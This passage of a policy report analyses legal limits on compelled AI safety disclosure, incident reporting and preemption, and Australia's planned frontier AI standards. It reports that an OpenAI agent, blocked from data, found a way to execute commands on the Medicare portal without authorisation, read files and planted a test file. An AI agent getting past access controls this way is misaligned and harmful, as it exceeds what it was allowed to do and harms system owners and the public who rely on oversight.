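On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit distinguished more clearly between facts and predictions in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business groups had challenged two California climate disclosure laws. One required companies with revenue above US$1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other required those with revenue above US$500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The first law covered about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

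The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that the majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they were facts about a company's operations that mattered to investors. The requirement therefore only had to pass intermediate scrutiny, which the court found it did.

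The court applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to disclose emissions from suppliers and customers, because those figures concerned other people's conduct. It applied the same standard to the climate-risk reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that these reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to make value judgements on a politically contested subject. California probably could not justify either requirement, because it could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

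This ruling helps states more than *X Corp. v. Bonta* did, because the panel accepted that a disclosure can be commercial speech if investors need it, even if it isn't part of an offer to sell anything. But the panel was divided, and it decided only whether to block the laws until the trial court rules on the merits. The losing side on each point could also ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

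### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The most direct test for AI developers so far concerns training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must address 12 topics, according to the trial court's ruling, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). It does not have to list every work. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but not whether it contained a particular drawing.

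Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over California's AI training data law at the end of 2025, arguing that it compelled speech and destroyed trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He did not rule that the law is constitutional.

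The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judges' questions do not always predict their votes, but the climate ruling gives California a useful precedent because a description of past training data is more like an emissions figure than a prediction.

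### Four demands on an AI developer

Suppose a state required a developer to publish a test result, such as the 55% virology score in the earlier audit example. A court that followed the climate ruling would probably uphold the requirement, because the score is a fact about the developer's own product that customers and investors could reasonably want to know. The state's position would be weaker if it chose a test that experts considered misleading. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a cancer warning on the weedkiller Roundup because the underlying science was in dispute, according to Legal Newsline's *California's 'ventriloquist' act has business world on its knee*. A state can reduce this problem by asking for the results of tests the developer already uses and letting the developer explain their limits.

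**A description of security measures** is also mostly factual. A developer takes no political position by stating who can access its model weights, whether it encrypts them and how it detects intruders. The practical objection is that a detailed public description might help a thief. The state could let the developer redact sensitive details, as California's SB 53 does, or collect the full description in confidence.

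**An opinion on catastrophic risk** is much harder for a state to compel. Suppose a developer had to publish its estimate of the chance that its model would contribute to a biological attack within five years. Like the climate-risk reports, the estimate would be a prediction from uncertain evidence, and people disagree sharply about both the size of such risks and how cautious a company should be. SB 53 does not require a number, but a large developer must still assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results. An opponent could argue that the state has defined catastrophic risk and forced the developer to discuss its product in those terms.

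California would have two good replies. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so most of its report describes what it did and found. And if strict scrutiny applied, preventing mass deaths would be an unusually strong government interest. It would be harder to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The Legislature found that the largest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which an opponent could use to argue that California didn't need to compel them. California could answer that voluntary reports leave out what a company most wants to hide, and that a company can stop publishing them at any time.

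In the climate ruling, the court also treated direct limits on emissions as less restrictive of speech than climate-risk reports. By the same reasoning, a state might find it easier to defend a rule requiring strong security for model weights than one requiring developers to give their opinions on the risk of theft. Disclosure rules can therefore be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than direct safety requirements, even though legislatures often choose disclosure because it seems milder.

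**A confidential incident report** is harder to call commercial speech than a published one, because customers and investors never see it. Confidentiality alone didn't save the child-safety assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta* either. The better defence is that an incident report can be narrow and factual, and that officials can't respond to an emergency they don't know about. A report that agents escaped a test environment on a certain date is factual in the same way as the workplace injury reports that governments have long required. Of SB 53's four kinds of incident, deception that shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk is the most open to challenge, since a developer has to make a contestable judgement before it knows whether to report.

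The broader disagreement is over who should decide what the public needs to know. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide, and that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. This fits one purpose of the First Amendment, helping people inform themselves.

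Opponents worry that the argument could justify compelling almost any disclosure. According to Legal Newsline, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that if a disclosure became commercial speech merely because an audience wanted it, a state could demand executives' political affiliations. Smith used almost the same example in his opinion. The objection is convincing against a general right to know, but less so against a requirement to report whether a safety test took place, because such a report makes a factual claim about the product.

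No known ruling has decided whether SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 complies with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court also has not decided which standard applies when a state compels a developer to assess its model's catastrophic risks.

### Trade secrets

A company can also object that disclosure destroys valuable property. In its lawsuit, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and the leading case applying this rule to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

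Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before it could sell a pesticide. It objected when Congress let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property, but held that whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

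- **Before October 1972**, the law gave no guarantee of secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably have relied on one.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law did guarantee confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From October 1978**, the law told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those conditions in exchange for permission to sell.

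Even where there was a taking, Monsanto had to seek compensation and could not simply block the disclosure.

An AI law that requires disclosure faces less legal risk if it states in advance what officials will publish and if officials keep any promises of confidentiality. SB 53 mostly avoids disputes over trade secrets by letting developers redact them. AB 2013 is more open to challenge, because xAI can argue that it collected some of its data before the law existed. But the high-level summary that AB 2013 requires may reveal little that a competitor could use.

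Later cases limited how far states can rely on *Monsanto*. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides and held that the government couldn't treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that justified taking part of the crop. A court reviewing a frontier AI law might have to decide whether an AI model is more like a dangerous pesticide or a raisin.

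### Federal demands for information

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, already has a power much like an Australian transparency notice. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions about their business and practices even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's power to demand reports that are reasonably specific and relevant to its work. The case did not involve a First Amendment claim.

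In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion-style chatbots: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, enforced age limits, and made money from users' engagement. Five weeks later, eSafety put similar questions to Character.AI and three smaller companies. An American regulator can therefore ask much of what eSafety asked, though questions about which content a company considers harmful might face the objections raised in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

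The FTC can't fine a company under section 6(b) for describing weak safeguards, but it can bring a separate case if the answers reveal unfair or deceptive conduct. It must protect trade secrets, and it usually publishes its findings as a general report. For example, it questioned social media and video companies in December 2020 but didn't publish its report until September 2024. A report on a fast-changing AI model would come far too late if it took that long.

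The federal government has also used national security powers to require disclosure. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence.

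In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted a final rule. Critics had argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorise routine oversight of AI, but courts had no final rule to review. A reporting duty that depends on an executive order is fragile because a new president can revoke the order in a day.

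### Whether federal law overrides the states

*Preemption* occurs when a valid federal law overrides a state law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempted state laws on frontier AI, so the California, New York and Illinois laws stood. Earlier attempts to stop the states had failed or were unfinished.

In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). That December, Trump's Executive Order 14365 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order could not repeal those laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to act, saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House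 moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power*, 2026).

In July the FTC also proposed a policy statement that state AI laws are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled.

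Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI. In exchange, it would have imposed federal duties on large frontier developers, with audits every six months and penalties of up to US$1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those duties would have been stricter than SB 53's but would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

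The two legislators' later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

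Trahan's approach would make federal law a minimum, but someone would have to decide which state laws are stronger. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than California's 15 days, but New York's supervisory office is harder to rank against Illinois's annual audit. The technology industry wants uniform rules instead. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Matt Schruers, head of an industry association, asking whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". A federal statute could provide one, but the compelled-speech problem would remain because the First Amendment limits Congress too.

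### 4chan and the limits of a foreign regulator's reach

A regulator may have clear power to demand information and still be unable to get it from a company abroad. In spring 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sent binding requests for information under the UK's Online Safety Act to 4chan, an American internet forum with about 1.4 million UK users. 4chan did not answer, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026).

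In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, after warning that it might add £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, DC. They argued that Ofcom had not served its demands properly and that the demands violated the First Amendment. They also relied on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, so he did not decide whether the First Amendment protects an American company from a foreign regulator's questions. The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator* quotes him as saying that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He added that if Ofcom won a judgment in Britain, it would probably have to enforce it in the United States, where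 4chan could defend itself.

Ofcom had meanwhile fined 4chan another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for lacking age checks, according to City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with a cartoon of a giant hamster. In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne treated this as an admission of defeat in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026).

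Byrne is hardly neutral, and Dawes was describing what might happen rather than abandoning the case. But Byrne's prediction about enforcement is plausible, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes a political blog which reported that companies had paid only two of Ofcom's 11 fines under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would go further and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

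Companies with a large business in a country are less likely to ignore its regulator. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's requests for content moderation data in a British court, which found that they had not shown the requests to be disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. X also eventually answered its Australian notice and agreed to pay a penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have customers and staff in many countries, so they have more to lose than 4chan by ignoring a regulator. A developer that releases an open model from abroad and has no local business could more easily refuse to comply.

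## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's planned frontier AI standards

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI found out in August and told Australian officials in September, though no law clearly required it to tell them. Unlike Ofcom, which knew what to ask 4chan, the officials could not ask OpenAI about the breach before then because they did not know it had happened.

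The government plans to close that gap with the Australian AI Standards, a law it expects to introduce in Parliament in 2027. It had not published a draft bill as of early December 2026, so the known details come from announcements, a government review and a parliamentary committee's advice.

### The breach

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent for internal use, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. When the site blocked access to some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

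OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The information the agent took is now public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Ministers said the impact was minor but called the incident unacceptable.

OpenAI's models had also visited three other government sites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September. But documents that the government tabled in Parliament two months later show that the agent turned to the Medicare portal only after trying and failing to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

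### Who knew what, and when

The tabled documents allow an unusually precise timeline. Dates are in eastern Australian time. The breach took place early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why many accounts give the earlier date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and neither OpenAI nor the government notices |
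| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Early September | Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who does not mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
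| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

The breach went undetected for up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to report it, and the government took another nine days to tell its own leaders. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident could have shortened only OpenAI's delay. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, would have expired on 15 August if it had started on 12 August.

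Those weeks mattered more because of the flaw itself than because of the data already taken. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent broke in, and presumably anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least the last month of that time.

The timeline also raises the question of whose knowledge should start a reporting deadline. OpenAI later said that Altman did not know of the breach when he met Marles, although others in the company did. If the deadline began only when senior executives learned of an incident, companies would have a reason not to tell them.

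The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then rated the incident as low in impact. A legal duty to report would need to name a recipient who is available at any hour and knows what to do with the report. That would be easier than most of the other improvements under discussion.

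Officials also worried that OpenAI would go public first. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, told the responsible minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Australians learned of the breach two weeks after the email. A duty to notify the government would not by itself have made the breach public any sooner.

### What the law required

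On 18 September officials advised their minister in writing that the breach had no regulatory implications. They may have been right. Data-breach laws usually require an organisation that holds personal information to report when someone gains access to it. Here the intruding agent's owner knew about the breach first, and nobody found that the agent had read personal information.

Foreign reporting laws would have been little help to Australia even if they applied. Reports under California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice go to Californian or EU officials, and neither gives Australia a right to be told about an attack on its own systems. Australia's online safety duty was not yet law.

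Reports differ on whether the breach was a crime. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the agent's entry had broken any Australian law, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's story, states that it had not. No court or prosecutor has said so publicly. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

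At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notifying authorities was at their discretion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply" as it learned of the breaches, and that a law could provide one. "We would support a framework on mandatory disclosures," he told the inquiry. Anthropic's regional head of policy, David Masters, said his company would be open to such a law. Anthropic had searched its records and found no breaches of Australian government systems.

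Both companies had reasons to be agreeable. Each had agreed to buy computing power from large Australian data centres that were still awaiting clearance. Supporting a duty in principle also commits them to little while its deadline, scope and penalties are unknown. But Kwon's account of the delay is partly believable, because a company that must invent its own reporting standard during an incident will tend to keep investigating until it feels sure. He conceded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported, but Australian law does not oblige the company to keep doing so.

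### From data centres to frontier developers

In 2025 the government dropped plans for a dedicated AI Act. It changed course on 15 July 2026, when Albanese announced the national AI Standards, which at first dealt mainly with the energy and water used by data centres and with payment for Australian creators, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. A new Office of AI in his department would write them.

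The idea of safety reports first appeared in a consultation paper that September. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) explains that developers authorised to carry out large-scale training in Australia could have been required to disclose certain incidents to the authorities. This requirement would not have covered the Medicare breach unless OpenAI had been training models in the country.

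Assistant minister Andrew Charlton described a broader approach on 8 October. The state would set a standard for a company's safety process, and the company would find, test, document and manage its own risks, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Charlton thought voluntary codes were often too weak under competitive pressure and that detailed rules went out of date as models changed. This reasoning closely matches Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation. He cited workplace safety and banking supervision as precedents but left open how the law would apply to foreign developers.

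The November plan covers "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", in the ministers' words quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Their joint media release, *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents*, lists six obligations, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. A company would have to:

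- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of its models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these obligations with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Officials said the institute would also carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age.

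The obligation to manage serious risks sounds closer to the EU's duty to reduce them than to California's reliance on developers' own promises, but "manage" could require much less than "reduce". If the bill follows Charlton's speech closely, the regulator might judge only whether a company has a sound process, and a company with a sound process could still decide to accept too much risk.

### What the rapid review recommended

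Also on 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations from a review that several agencies carried out after the breach. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence behind the recommendations or Marles's claim that the review found Australia's cyber protections to be very good.

The most relevant recommendation is to require reports, by set deadlines, on cyber incidents involving AI agents and on *misaligned behaviour*, meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This requirement would cover far more than California's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death or injury. The Medicare breach would easily qualify, and the failed attempt on the health institute's data might too, since the agent could have been misbehaving even though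 it obtained no data.

Without some threshold of seriousness, a wide definition could bring the regulator more reports than it can read. Developers run enormous numbers of agents, and small departures from instructions may be common. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of test and training runs. Another email like the Medicare one could be overlooked among minor reports.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and said it had begun to carry them out. Several are only to consider or explore a change, so accepting those doesn't commit the government to passing one.

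### Embedded evaluators

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had held the October hearing, sent Albanese a letter of early advice on 12 October. All six obligations announced in November reflect recommendations in that letter. The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, makes 46 non-binding recommendations on subjects from copyright to the licensing of data centres.

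For frontier developers, the committee recommended active monitoring of risks, clear deadlines for incident reports, and independent evaluation and auditing. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee envisages evaluators who work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, which entitles a visiting auditor to "materials" once a year. An embedded evaluator could watch staff set up a test and ask why they had left out a safeguard.

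Such a person probably would not have noticed the Medicare breach in June, because there were so many runs to examine. They would have had a better chance of finding that OpenAI was not checking its agents' runs well enough to catch a break-in. They might also have heard about the breach in August, when only company staff knew. Their terms of access would determine whether they could have told the Australian government, and the committee's proposal does not appear to settle those terms.

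Finding the evaluators may be harder than writing the rule. The Australian Computer Society responded to the November plan by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" It wanted the government to set skill requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents.

### The dispute over limited-use protection

Limited-use protections restrict what officials can do with a company's incident report, and are meant to make it easier for the company to decide to report. Australia already has such protections for some cyber incident reports, and the rapid review recommended exploring similar ones for AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

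Suppose a developer's poor safeguards have let an agent break into a government system, and the fine for those safeguards is A$50 million. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that officials will discover the break-in unaided. If it reports the break-in, and officials can use the report freely, it expects to pay the full A$50 million. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of paying A$50 million plus a fine for not reporting. Staying silent is therefore cheaper on average unless the fine for not reporting exceeds A$450 million.

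If officials can't use the report to impose a penalty, but have a 20% chance of proving the case by other means, reporting has an expected cost of A$10 million. A fine of just over A$50 million for silence is then enough to make reporting cheaper. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out publicity, leaks by employees and ordinary decency. It still shows why a legislature might want to stop officials from using reports to penalise the companies that make them, even when reporting is compulsory. A duty to report is weak if officials seldom discover breaches, and in the Medicare case they had discovered nothing.

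The objection is that the protection works by letting some companies escape fines. In the example, a developer whose safeguards were bad enough to deserve a fine of A$50 million now has an 80% chance of paying nothing. It might even report early and in great detail so that the protection covers as much damaging evidence as possible.

The committee's October letter proposed protecting information that companies disclose voluntarily. The final report extends this protection to information that the law would require companies to give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use this information to apply penalties, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties where appropriate.

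This is a sensible compromise if "independently" has a workable meaning. All the government's initial information about the Medicare breach came from OpenAI's email. Services Australia then examined its own server logs, which would probably count as independent evidence that the agent had got in. Proving that OpenAI had been careless would require the company's internal records, and officials would know to ask for them only because of the email. If the law excluded any evidence officials found by following up a report, the protection would come close to immunity. If it excluded only the report itself, a company's lawyers might see little benefit in the protection and advise the company to say as little as possible.

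Parliament could also limit the protection to prompt and truthful reports. According to HeadTopics, companies that made timely reports were expected to receive some protection. An email sent 29 days after discovery would probably miss any rapid-reporting deadline.

None of this is government policy yet. The government did not mention limited-use protection in its November announcement, although it accepted the review's recommendation to explore the idea. Adopting it would be a change from the Online Safety Act, which gives companies no such protection.

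### Proposed crimes

The review also asked the government to consider two changes to criminal law. One would apply criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would presumably not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

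The failure-to-prevent offence would make companies more cautious about reporting, because an early report would help prove that harmful conduct had taken place. Piper Alderman describes the committee's protection as a restriction on regulators, and it is unclear whether it would also restrict police and prosecutors. If it did not, a developer could be protected from a fine but still face a criminal trial over the same email.

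A crime of egregious non-compliance could have the opposite effect if it covered deliberate concealment. In the worked example, reporting becomes attractive when officials either treat honest reports more gently or punish silence more harshly. A law could do both by giving limited protection to companies that report on time and allowing prosecution of those that hide serious incidents. The review's published recommendations allow that design but don't specify it.

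### What is still undecided

The government was still writing the legislation when it announced the regulator, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). It expected to give more details by the end of 2026.

| Subject | Announced by early December 2026 | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia | Whether the test uses training compute, capability, revenue or something else |
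| Incident reports | Mandatory and "rapid" | Which incidents count, the deadline, and when it starts |
| Risk | Companies must manage "serious" risks | What counts as serious, and how much risk may remain |
| Evaluation | Companies must allow it | How much access evaluators get, and whether they work inside the company |
| Penalties | "Significant" | The amounts, and whether directors and senior officers are liable |
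| Protection for reports | None announced | Whether to include it, and how far it extends |
| Commencement | None announced | The date, and any transition period |

The government's only definition of frontier AI so far is "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". A company could not tell from this definition whether it would have to comply with the planned standards.

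The law's usefulness may depend on the regulator's power over models trained abroad. OpenAI's agent was running on an unreleased model in internal tests, and no Australian customer was using it. The obligation to maintain security controls "across all stages of development" suggests that the government wants the law to cover such tests. It would enforce this through access to the Australian market, so it would have the same problem as Ofcom with any developer that does no business there.

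Inspecting a laboratory in San Francisco is also harder than fining its Australian office. The committee suggested that developers training offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia could then rely on an evaluation by, for example, the British institute. But that institute would need similar access and permission to share its findings, and the developer's home government might object. Another reason Albanese's government wants training to take place in Australia is that it expects this to bring "access and influence" with frontier companies. It is therefore trying to attract the developers it proposes to regulate, and it has yet to decide how strict the rules will be.

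## Chemical accident rules in the United States

Australia's planned standards and the frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois have no track record yet. American chemical plants have had to file reports on rare disasters since 1999, so their record offers some evidence on how such reports work. Congress created the scheme in 1990, when it added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe et al., 2007) traces the scheme to two accidents. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989.

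### A general duty and a written plan

Section 112(r) begins with an enforceable *general duty clause*. Under it, anyone who runs a plant that handles extremely hazardous substances must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the harm if a release occurs. The clause sets no minimum quantity and covers substances that no regulator has listed. It resembles Australia's Digital Duty of Care, except that private citizens can't sue under it.

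The second part, the *Risk Management Program*, is narrower. It applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. Each plant must assess its hazards, run an accident prevention programme, prepare for emergencies, and file a summary, called a *risk management plan*, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

More dangerous processes have more requirements. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains that a process has few requirements if it has caused no harm off-site in five years and its worst accident would not reach places such as schools or hospitals. Many processes at refineries and chemical factories have the most requirements, which closely follow worker-safety rules from 1992.

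EPA can penalise a plant for failing to file a plan or for failing to run a proper prevention programme, so *P₁* and *P₂* in Coglianese and Lazer's model are both positive. The general duty clause can also apply to a plant that followed its written plan if the plan was too weak.

### What one plant would file

Suppose a water treatment plant keeps four one-ton containers of chlorine, enough to bring it into the program. This example uses EPA's method.

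For its worst case, the plant must assume that one full container empties as a gas within ten minutes, in calm weather that keeps the gas concentrated. It can't assume that an alarm or an employee would stop the leak. A model then estimates how far the gas could travel before it became too dilute to cause serious harm. If that distance is three miles, the plant draws a circle of that radius, which covers about 28 square miles. With 1,500 residents per square mile, it would report about 42,000 people within the circle. No single leak would expose all of them, because the wind would carry the gas in one direction.

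The plant also describes a more likely accident, such as a leaking hose. The rest of the filing includes the plant's accidents over the past five years, its investigations of incidents, and its prevention efforts, according to EPA (2013). The plant must file again at least every five years, and since 2004 it has had to add any reportable accident to its filing within six months.

These rules give a plant less freedom than California's SB 53 gives an AI developer, which chooses its own tests and scenarios. EPA sets the main assumptions, so readers can compare worst-case scenarios across plants.

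The threshold for reporting an accident is also low. One injured employee who needs medical treatment can be enough, whereas the European rules of the time generally required six people to be hospitalized if the injuries were confined to the plant. Kleindorfer and colleagues found about ten times as many reported accidents under the American rules as under the European ones. But the American rules covered nearly five times as many plants, so the lower threshold may explain only a doubling in reports per plant.

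### Restricting access to the worst cases

Worst-case estimates show residents how far a toxic cloud might travel, but they could also help a terrorist choose a target. After warnings about putting the estimates online, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act in 1999, which restricted public access to the worst-case part of the plans.

Congress tried to preserve some scrutiny. Anyone can read paper copies of the estimates in a federal reading room for a limited number of plants, and for any plant whose accidents could reach where they live or work. Officials and contractors who need the estimates can obtain them, and a plant can publish its own.

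The reading rooms have been a poor substitute for publication. EPA concedes that even large states have few of them, generally far from the communities at risk. Secrecy also hindered evaluation. For its *OSWER Risk Management Program Evaluation Scoping Project* (2013), EPA hired a consulting firm to work out how to measure the effect of inspections. The firm didn't have access to EPA's list of high-risk plants, because EPA had derived the list from worst-case estimates and the consultants would have had to study for an exam to see it.

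The government's own studies support both sides. In 2000, the Justice Department found that even assembling already public information could help criminals identify targets. The same year, EPA found that publishing risk management plans would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents.

Later research eased the security concern somewhat. EPA cited a database of deliberate attacks on the process industries that contained no terrorist attack in North America after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. But access to the most sensitive estimates has been restricted for almost as long as plants have filed them, so we can't infer that full publication would be safe.

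Policy on the less sensitive information has changed repeatedly. Rules adopted in 2024 let people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant ask it for details of its chemical hazards. EPA also put much of its database online. In February 2026, EPA proposed ending that right and keeping the database online, but without a map and with searches only by county or plant name.

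EPA receives the worst-case estimates regardless of what the public can see, whereas SB 53 does not automatically give California's officials access to a developer's unredacted safety framework.

### Whether accidents became rarer

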